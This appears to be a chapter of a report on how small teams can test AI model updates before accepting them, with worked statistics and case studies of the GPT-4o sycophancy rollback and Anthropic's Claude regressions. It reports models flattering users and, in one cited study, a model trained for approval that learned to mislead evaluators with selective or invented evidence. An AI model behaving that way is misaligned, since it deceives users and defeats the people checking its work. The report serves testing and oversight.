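People tend to like a model that agrees with them, which is a problem if a unit accepts updates based on user satisfaction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four assistants by giving one model different instructions. They first challenged each assistant repeatedly with wrong answers to factual questions. The assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most agreeable version.

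Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or drafted emails with one of the four. In the policy discussions, they were least satisfied with the accurate assistant, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. The researchers measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so they didn't show that people prefer wrong answers, and the accurate assistant's tone may have put people off. The most agreeable version was rated no higher than the unmodified model, but its satisfaction scores also didn't reveal that it abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

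Other experiments found a clearer preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality. In 2025, users in an OpenAI trial also liked a flattering update that the company later withdrew. An office can still ask its staff whether they like a new version, but should keep their answers separate from the scores for correctness.

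### What scoring errors cost

Suppose an old chatbot answers 90% of an office's questions correctly and the new version answers 85%. The staff who score the answers catch 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flag 5% of the right ones. The error rates they measure are:

old: 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 5% = 10.5%

new: 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 5% = 13.25%

The measured drop is 2.75 points, although the true drop is 5. The old version's measured error rate is almost exactly right because the missed errors and false flags nearly cancel out. An office that already knew the old version's accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that its scorers were reliable.

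The drop shrinks by a factor equal to the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, here 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Statisticians call this number Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one who flags answers at random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relationship for AI models that score other models' answers. With a separate set of questions for each version, and the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate as before, the office needs

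N = 2.487² × (0.105 × 0.895 + 0.1325 × 0.8675) / 0.0275² ≈ 1,710

questions per version, compared with about 540 if the scoring were perfect. Other error rates give these results:

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Measured drop | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5 points | 540 |
| 90% | 5% | 4.25 points | 900 |
| 60% | 0% | 3 points | 950 |
| 60% | 5% | 2.75 points | 1,710 |
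| 60% | 14% | 2.3 points | 3,700 |

The last row uses the rates that Chi and colleagues found for endorsement. False flags have such a large effect because there are far more right answers than wrong ones. Eliminating a 5% false-flag rate saves almost as many questions as raising the catch rate from 60% to 90%, and it is much easier because an expert would have to check only the flagged answers, about one in eight.

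Scoring errors also weaken paired comparisons, in which both versions answer the same questions. If 11% of the answers change between right and wrong, about 270 questions are enough with perfect scoring. Staff who score every answer independently, with the error rates above, need about 1,440, because they will often flag only one of two equally good answers. They can avoid most of this increase by scoring only the questions on which the versions' final answers differ. If the versions give the same final answer whenever both are right or both are wrong, about 525 questions are enough, and staff have to score only about 58 pairs of answers.

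### Errors that become harder to see

If the office knows its scorers' error rates, it can correct the measured figures by subtracting the false-flag rate and dividing by J. For the new version, (13.25% − 5%) / 0.55 gives the true error rate of 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI scorers, with their error rates estimated from cases with known answers. The correction restores the full 5-point drop, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, because dividing by 0.55 also magnifies the random error.

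The correction also assumes that scorers are equally good at catching both versions' errors, but retraining can make errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to give answers that people would approve of. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, without knowing which version had written it. They caught 59% of the original model's wrong answers but only 35% of the retrained model's. The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it taught the model to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

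Suppose the office's new chatbot has changed in the same way, so that staff catch 60% of the old version's errors but only 35% of the new one's. They would measure an error rate of 0.15 × 35% + 0.85 × 5% = 9.5% for the new version. It would seem one percentage point better than the old version when it is actually 5 points worse. Adding more questions would only make the staff more certain of the wrong conclusion.

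*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such reversals when an AI model does the scoring. One AI scorer had a J of 0.38 for one model's biology answers and only 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler used a single correction for both models in a biology comparison, the result favored the wrong model with high confidence. He recommends measuring J separately for each model, and the same precaution makes sense for human scorers.

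### Hospitals that rerun their own scans

Hospitals that check imaging AI after a software update are the closest civilian parallel to the six operators. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The software outlines organs on CT scans so that doctors can plan radiation treatment around them. After an upgrade in 2025, the hospital's team ran the new version on the same 75 patients' scans they had used to assess the old one, and compared the results with outlines that physicians had approved for treatment.

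Average results for the head and neck, chest and male pelvis were stable or slightly better, but in one chest patient the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. Results for the spinal cord showed a statistically significant decline, but the team warned against taking it at face value because the comparison had mixed up two anatomical structures. They concluded that hospitals should review individual cases after an update and report rare failures separately from the averages.

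Even so, a gross failure that affects 5% of chest patients has about a 40% chance of not appearing in any of the hospital's 18 chest scans. The scans also showed mostly typical anatomy. A physician therefore still has to review every outline before treatment.

The testers at MD Anderson were mainly specialists in radiation physics. But once experts have stored the correct answers, parts of the work require much less expertise. *EASE*, a paper on software that measures brain tumours, describes a protocol in which the hospital reruns 20 reference scans after every update. If the tumour outlines haven't changed, the hospital can deploy the update. If they have, a neuroradiologist scores them again, and an additional rule applies to any tumour whose measured volume changes by more than 25%. A technician could run the scans and check for changes without being able to judge whether the outlines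 are correct.

Users may also notice some regressions without any test. *Beyond overall accuracy* discusses an update to software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. After the update, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, the software correctly cleared 23.1% of people without the disease, down from 45.8%. Nurses at a clinic using that software would probably notice the extra people waiting for follow-up tests, even if they knew nothing about the threshold.

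### Whether users should judge at all

The best argument for involving users is that formal tests measure only what somebody thought to measure. Nurses, for example, know how long their queue normally is and are there on the day it grows. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites several studies in which users found problems that expert auditors had overlooked. Automated checks can't safely replace people either. In a batch of customer transactions described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI scorer reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Users also keep seeing the model's work after testing ends, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that pooling their reports would reveal harms that central evaluations miss. However, the earlier studies it builds on were mostly small.

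However, a test by users can be worse than no test. Users are poor at catching wrong answers that look right, which are the most dangerous ones. A commander who knows that nobody has tested a detector will be careful with it. If six experienced operators have approved it, the commander may cancel the second sonar search, even though the operators may have approved it only because its errors are hard to see.

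A user's complaint about a specific output is good evidence of a problem because someone can check that output, but an absence of complaints is weak evidence that the model works. A receiving unit should therefore let any operator's complaint delay an update until someone has investigated it, and shouldn't accept an update just because nobody complained.

Most of these experiments also tested people with little experience of the task. An operator who has looked at sonar pictures for ten years may judge them far better than a stranger judges a therapist's reply. The unit can measure how well its own operators judge sonar pictures.

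### Planted cases, hidden labels and score sheets

The test designer can measure how well testers judge by mixing in cases with known answers, without revealing which they are. These cases should include errors by both versions of the model, because one version's errors may be harder to spot. A few dozen cases give only a rough estimate. If a tester catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

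The two versions disagree on 20 of the planted passes, which gives the six operators some suitable cases. But all 20 contain a test object, so an operator who called every shape a mine would get them all right. The designer therefore also needs disputed pictures of harmless shapes, such as rocks that divers have identified. If the operators then judge 80% of the known pictures correctly, the unit can estimate that their count of 168 errors against 132, a difference of 36, reflects a true difference of about 60.

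The viewer that shows the pictures should hide which version gave which answer. In experiments by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them. Knowing which answer comes from the update could sway an operator in the same way. For chatbots, the viewer should also randomize the two answers' positions, although operators may still recognize a version by its distinctive style.

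A fixed score sheet can direct attention to errors people would otherwise miss. In a second survey, Virk and Liu rearranged the AI's explanations into separate steps, and eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five of ten before. When they also listed alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests keeping the sheet short. The questions should be concrete, and some should cover omissions, such as whether a contract summary gives the deadline.

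Score sheets have limits. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' experiment missed 40% of the endorsement even with a form listing nine specific items. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowdworkers rated summaries on four criteria but didn't really distinguish between them. The radiologists in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* could only agree or disagree with the AI. This format is quick enough for routine use, but radiologists who see the AI's marks first may be swayed by them. In an acceptance test, operators should record their own judgement before they see either version's answer.

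Adding a second scorer for each case helps only modestly on its own. Suppose two people each catch 60% of wrong answers and flag 5% of right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the office counts an answer as wrong when either person flags it, they catch 84% of wrong answers but also flag nearly 10% of right ones. The number of questions needed per version falls only from 1,710 to about 1,380, while the scoring per question doubles. If an expert then checks the flagged answers and removes the false flags, about 660 questions are enough. Real scorers tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the saving would be smaller. Disagreements between scorers are still useful because they show which questions are hard to judge, and they can be very common. The 468 crowdworkers who rated chatbot answers for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) agreed only weakly, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

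People should not have to judge from memory or score sheets whether the update is worse. In a study by Bo and colleagues, students who had used two chatbots couldn't tell which had helped them more. A simple program can match the operators' marks to the answer key, count the cases that changed between right and wrong, and compare the upper bound on the drop with the non-inferiority margin. The program should show nothing until all the planned cases are in, so that nobody stops the test early. It should then list every case that went from right to wrong, so that somebody looks at each one.

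## Updates that passed their checks and failed in use

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each published detailed accounts of changes that passed their internal checks and then made their products worse. Both companies have far more staff, data and trial users than six sonar operators have.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding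 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and a readiness to agree).

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 when user ratings make up a fifth of the total, but raising their share to two fifths puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.72 to 0.68.

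The update generally did well on automated evaluations before release, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

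The trial was a poor check on flattery because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it had just added to the model's training. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely but would still have missed the flattery.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific objection. In either case, OpenAI released the model because trial users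 liked it, and later said this had been a mistake.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

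The rollback didn't remove the whole problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding, and it didn't replace GPT-4o as the default until August, when it switched to GPT-5, a less validating model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, though they didn't tie these to the few days of the April update. A unit that compares each update only with the previous one can drift in the same way, which is why the sonar operators wrote down a fixed floor.

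### Anthropic's servers in August and September 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of three faults that made Claude's replies worse. The faults came from the software and settings that run the models and deliver their replies, not from retraining.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the system spread work among servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

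The second fault came from a wrong setting applied to some of Anthropic's servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should rarely appear, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai in the middle of the reply.

The third came from an attempt to improve how the software chooses each word. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks at random from the more likely ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find those words, and a bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. An older workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

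Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and released changes to a small "canary" group first. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company as admitting that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, it might write a faulty line of code, see the program crash and fix the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would count this as a success, even though the user sees a slower and clumsier assistant.

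The first fault also affected too few requests for an ordinary evaluation to detect. An evaluation on separate test machines might not go through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

Users were the first to notice the problem and began reporting worse replies in early August. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes developers sharing bad outputs on social media while others speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had secretly changed the model. Quality had fallen, but by Anthropic's account the speculation about the cause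 was wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

Anthropic began rolling out a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished two weeks later. It reversed the setting that caused the stray characters after eight days. The word-selection bug lasted about ten days on one model and 18 on another. Anthropic thanked users in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), for "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the bugs.

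Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely words. Some programmers thought the company was relying too heavily on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one of them, Mike Hearn, who pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. A test like that doesn't raise an alarm by itself if the bug returns.

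### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, lets a Claude model read and edit files and run commands, and it keeps a record of the work so far. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced weeks of complaints to three changes in this product. Again, none of the changes involved retraining a model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because at the higher setting it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the checks did detect this regression. Anthropic considered this a good trade and told users about the change, but users disagreed, and the company restored the old default on 7 April.

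The second change, on 26 March, was meant to reduce computing costs when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later step, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had started. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff, and it lasted 15 days.

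The third change was a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final reply. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. Engineers then took lines out of the prompt one at a time and compared the results on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

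The prompt line came out on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so their effects were confounded. A user who found Claude Code worse that week would naturally have blamed the new model, while a big enough improvement in the model could have hidden the damage from the prompt. Removing one line of the prompt at a time was a way to separate the two effects.

Each change affected different people at different times, so users noticed a general decline with no clear pattern. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a different version of the program from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also hindered the investigation. One of them suppressed the memory bug in most sessions, so testing the public version didn't reveal it either.

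Some users were angry by then. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's replies. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes users who assumed the problem was their own. One widely read complaint, *Issue*, blamed updates from February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a February change had only hidden the model's reasoning, not affected it. The earliest of the three changes Anthropic later identified dates from March.

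### What users noticed, and how soon

| Change | What users saw | Retraining | Days before rollback or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | Yes | 4 |
| Wrong servers | Worse replies to some requests | No | 30 |
| Stray characters | Thai or Chinese in English replies | No | 8 |
| Word-selection bug | Erratic quality | No | 10 to 18 |
| Shorter reasoning | A less capable assistant | No | 34 |
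| Deleted reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | No | 15 |
| Length limit | Worse code | No | 4 |

Conspicuous faults generally ended sooner than subtle ones. Anyone can see that a Thai word doesn't belong in an English reply, but a slightly worse answer is hard to distinguish from normal variation in quality. The length limit was a subtle fault that Anthropic still removed quickly, because engineers were already looking for causes and an evaluation found it.

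Complaints are a weak signal when a fault affects few requests. Suppose a service normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100, and a fault makes people ten times as likely to complain about the replies it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, it adds about 72 complaints a day, which is within the normal variation. If it affects 16%, it adds about 1,440. So even a company with millions of users may not be able to detect a fault from complaints until it affects more requests, and a naval unit with a few drones may never get enough complaints to detect it.

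Specific reports were more useful than general ones. Anthropic credited people who used its feedback command, or posted examples that others could reproduce, with ultimately allowing it to find and fix the Claude Code faults. Unlike a complaint that Claude has become stupid, a saved session in which Claude forgets its plan after the user takes a lunch break gives an engineer something to replay, and perhaps a clue that the break matters.

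### Changes without a new model

The Anthropic episodes are relevant to acceptance testing even though the weights stayed the same, because customers rely on the whole service. An office that used Sonnet 4 and tested only when a new model replaced it would have run no test in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, when users think a model has got worse, the cause is often a change in the tools or infrastructure around it.

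The same could happen with the sonar detector. If an engineer changes the software that turns echoes into pictures, the detector may start missing objects even though its weights haven't changed. The unit should therefore treat any change between the sonar and the operator's screen as a reason to test, and ask its suppliers to announce them.

Whether testers can find a fault also depends on how they reach the model. The Claude Code faults didn't affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. An office that tested the model through the API would have missed the faults its programmers were encountering in Claude Code. In the 2025 episode, the routing fault affected fewer than four in a million requests through Google's cloud service, so customers testing there were very unlikely to encounter it.

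### Regressions that leave no report

We can't estimate from these cases how often developers' checks fail. When a check catches a bad update before release, the developer fixes or discards it and seldom publishes anything, so the public would hear mostly about the misses even if checks caught 19 of every 20 bad updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions for the April 2025 update, and evaluations of intelligence and safety cut them to a handful before the user trial. Some of the discarded versions may have had serious regressions.

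The cases may also overstate how well users notice regressions. Developers write these reports because people complained, so a regression that nobody noticed would not have produced one. The three episodes show that large numbers of users can notice some faults that evaluations miss, but not what share of faults users notice. That share may be low for errors that look like good answers, since people did poorly in experiments on judging AI outputs.

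The developers also chose what to disclose. OpenAI and its employees disagree about what the testers said, and no outsider can check Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality to save capacity. Still, both companies admitted embarrassing errors, including a decision to overrule their own testers and a month-long fault, so I find the technical details more believable than a clean success story. The admissions don't prove that those details are correct.

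### What six people could have caught

Suppose six office workers had two days to check the GPT-4o update. If they had just used it and said whether they liked it, they would probably have approved it, as the trial users did. They would have done better with 20 bad ideas prepared beforehand, such as the cereal cafe, and a score sheet that asked whether each reply pointed out the main flaw. If the old version did so for 18 ideas, and the new one for only ten of those and no others, there would be eight negative flips and no positive ones. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all eight being negative would be 1 in 256.

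Such a test is quick to write once somebody has thought of the problem. Thacker (2025) published an evaluation of flattery, *Introducing the Glazing Score*, on 30 April, within days of the release. Thinking of the problem before a release is harder. If the old version was already sycophantic, comparing it with the new one would show a smaller drop, so the six would also need a minimum score for the new version.

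The rule that any tester's complaint delays an update would have held back the GPT-4o update, but the people who felt uneasy about it were experienced model designers, and office workers might not have felt that way. The rule would also delay harmless updates that made testers uneasy, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens.

Catching the misrouted requests would have depended more on luck. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually did too. Six people who each held five conversations in early August would therefore have had roughly 30 chances to encounter the fault, however many messages they sent. At a rate of 0.8% per conversation, they would have had about a 79% chance (0.992³⁰) of missing it entirely. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, that chance falls to about 0.5%, but they would still have had to recognise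 a poor reply as a fault. A single acceptance test in July would have found nothing, so the office would have had to repeat the same questions every week or so.

The three Claude Code changes would have needed different checks. To catch the shorter reasoning, the six could have compared the default settings before and after the update, then run their hardest tasks under both. A small team would struggle to detect the 3% drop from the length limit. If that means three percentage points, and 11% of results flip between versions, a paired test needs about 750 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 200 tasks, the chance is about 36%.

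The deleted reasoning is the fault that six ordinary users had the best chance of finding. An automated test that runs without a break never triggers it, but people leave a session open, go to lunch and come back more than an hour later. If three of the six had done that and then found Claude repeating work it had finished in the morning, they could have noted the time of the break and sent the session to Anthropic. Anthropic's employees took breaks too, but the unrelated experiment hid the bug from most of them, so the six would have needed the same version of the program, with the same settings, as the colleagues who were going to rely on it.

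## Accepting, restricting or rejecting the update

After the test produces a table of flips, the unit has to decide which version its drones will use. It can accept the new version, reject it, accept it only for some conditions, or postpone the decision and test further.

| Outcome | When it fits | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The upper bound on the drop is below the margin, the new version finds every must-pass case, and no complaint is open | Crews rely on a worse detector until somebody notices |
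| Accept for some conditions | Results are good in some conditions and doubtful in others, and crews can tell which is which before they start | Crews use the doubtful version wherever they misjudge the conditions |
| Test further | The margin lies within the range of drops that fit the result | A better version sits unused while crews run trials |
| Reject | The new version misses a must-pass case, or even the smallest drop that fits the result exceeds the margin | Crews go on missing mines that the new version would have found |

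Rejecting an update feels safe because crews know the old version. But its 90% detection rate applies to the kinds of object in the 200 passes, and an enemy can change what it lays. Suppose a new type of mine now makes up a fifth of all mines in the unit's waters. The old version finds 40% of that type and the new version finds 90%. On the familiar types, the new version has dropped from 90% to 86%. Over all mines, the two versions find:

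old: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80.0%

new: 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 90% = 86.8%

The version that did worse in the test would find more mines, as it does whenever the new type makes up more than about 7% of the total. The 200 passes can't show this because they included no mines of that type. Somebody has to plant a few dummy mines of the new type and include the results in the decision.

The time until the next version also matters. If it is six months away, a week of extra trials takes up little of that time. If the developer retrains every week, a five-day trial leaves only two days to use the result before the next version arrives. The unit may then do better to reject the update, tell the developer what looked wrong, and wait.

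### The sonar decision

The six operators can't tell from 14 negative flips and six positive ones whether the true drop is within their margin. The new version found all four must-pass objects, so under their own rules they can neither accept nor reject it. One of them then sorts the flips by seabed.

| Seabed | Passes | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| Sand, mud and debris | 150 | 5 | 5 |

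On rock, the old version found 44 objects and the new one found 36, with nine of the ten flips negative. If the update had done no harm there, the chance of nine or more negative flips in ten would be 11/1,024, or about 0.011, which looks like proof of a regression.

The uncorrected p-value for rock overstates the evidence of a regression, because the operators picked out rock after seeing that it had the most negative flips. They would have noticed nine flips on cylinders or in rough water just as readily. The four factors have 12 levels between them, so there were at least 12 chances for a pattern like this to arise by luck. A simple and cautious correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of groups, which gives 0.13. Including pairs of conditions, such as wedges on rock, raises the number of groups to 65 and the corrected p-value to 0.70. If the operators' dated page had named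 the four seabeds as the groups to compare, they would have multiplied by only four, giving 0.043, and could have reported a regression on rock from the same flips.

The 16-point drop on rock is probably an exaggeration too, because the worst result among several groups is usually partly bad luck. To check it, the operators need new passes over rock, and they should write down the rule for judging them first. They should leave out the original 50 passes, which prompted the suspicion that the update does worse on rock. If a fifth of rock passes keep flipping, about 40 new ones give an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point drop, and about 120 give the same chance of detecting a 10-point drop. If the designer held back ten recordings per combination, 180 of them are over rock, and the operators could finish the same afternoon. Otherwise, a crew has to go out and plant objects. Either way, this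 is far more practical than trying to bring the overall drop within the margin.

Meanwhile, the drones still need one of the two versions for rock, and keeping the old one as a precaution takes less evidence than concluding that the new one is worse. If the pattern is luck, the two versions are about equally good on rock and keeping the old one loses little. If there is a real drop of 10 points, the new version would miss ten more mines in every 100. Even an operator who thinks the pattern is probably luck should therefore prefer the old version on rock for now. The new type of mine could reverse that choice. If it made up a fifth of the mines on rock, the new version would find slightly more mines overall, even after a 10-point drop on the familiar types.

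The other three seabeds look fine, with five flips each way and an upper bound of about 3.5 points. But that figure is biased in favor of the new version because the operators got it by removing the worst part of the data. About 165 fresh passes over those seabeds would give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing the test there.

The operators should therefore report "test further" and keep using the old version on rocky seabed. They should also keep it elsewhere, unless the commander has a reason to want the new version now, such as the new type of mine, and signs for it. Using different versions on different types of seabed works only if crews have a reliable chart and can load either version before launch. A lane that crosses both sand and rock would get the old version throughout. A restriction such as "not for half-buried objects" would be useless, since nobody knows what is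 half-buried until after the search.

### Safeguards for a weak test

Two days of testing will let some bad updates through, especially those that fail only in rare conditions. Such a test is tolerable because the unit can limit the damage afterwards.

The Department of Defense's manual for AI systems requires a programme's test strategy to include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. The strategy must also list the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Test organisations must support automatic alerts or shutdown and the ability to "revert to prior versions or safer modes". They must also enable timely detection of data drift, which occurs when inputs no longer resemble those the model learned from. The manual doesn't specify how much drift is too much, how quickly the old version must be back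 in service, or whether anyone should practise restoring it.

One safeguard is to run the new version alongside the old one on the same live recordings, while showing crews only the old version's output. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that at first hid the AI's findings from radiologists so that wrong findings could not sway a doctor or delay a patient's care. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had a model predict how long each child would stay. The hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians, and scored them against the actual lengths of stay.

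That hospital's own records supplied the ground truth, since they show how long each child stayed. The sonar unit has no such records, so silent running would produce only a list of disagreements between the two versions in the waters surveyed that week, and an operator or a diver would have to settle each one. Silent running also requires a drone computer with room for two models, or somebody to run the new version later on saved recordings. A detector that changes every week would be out of date long before a six-month trial ended. Silent running also can't show how crews will behave with the new version, since they never see it.

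*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, would like the trials to become mandatory.

In a staged release, a few drones get the new version first. If it misses five more mines in every 100 and a tenth of the fleet carries it, the fleet as a whole misses about one more in every 200. This limits the harm, but to detect the misses the unit has to send a drone with the old version over the same lanes or plant objects along the route. It also needs a written rule for when to widen the release. Otherwise it could take a week without reported problems over sand as evidence that the new version works on every seabed.

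Error reports are much more useful if each includes a version number. Without one, three crews who report missed wedges may seem to have unrelated problems when all three drones were running the same bad update. The version number must cover the weights, the settings and the software between the sonar and the screen. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, call for procedures to verify that every deployed system is running only the correct configuration. They treat retraining as a modification like any other.

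A drift alarm compares current inputs or outputs with a baseline. If the detector normally flags between 70 and 130 shapes a day, a day with 50 is a reason to investigate. The cause could be a faulty sonar, an unusually clean seabed or a detector that no longer recognises cylinders, and the alarm can't distinguish between them. The alarm needs a separate baseline for each seabed, someone on duty to respond, and a threshold loose enough that false alarms don't lead crews to ignore it.

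Rollback requires a stored copy of the old version that still runs on the current drones, and someone with the authority to order its return. Operators can easily rehearse it in harbour by restoring the old version on one drone, timing how long that takes, replaying the four must-pass recordings and comparing the outputs with those on file. They will then find out before going to sea if a software upgrade has broken the old version. The old version must also be worth restoring, unlike the one OpenAI went back to in April 2025, which still flattered its users. Rollback doesn't correct mistakes in lanes that crews have already declared clear, so the unit has to use the version numbers in its log to find the lanes that the faulty version searched, and search them again.

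The evidence on how organisations carry out such measures is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found repeated calls for named owners, feedback channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### Changes that nobody announces

A unit can test an update only if it knows about it, and an office that uses a hosted chatbot may not know. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document an identifier that customers can use to stay on one version. Only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several different models since May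 2024.

None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. A single rater scored them from public information, so some may have internal controls they don't describe. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that limit competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing. An office should therefore read its contract before planning a test.

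Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or re-evaluation: a change in capability, a measured drift in behaviour, and a change to a component. The component trigger is probably the easiest for a receiver to write into a contract, because a vendor knows when it has edited a system prompt or replaced a safety filter, while someone has to test for drift.

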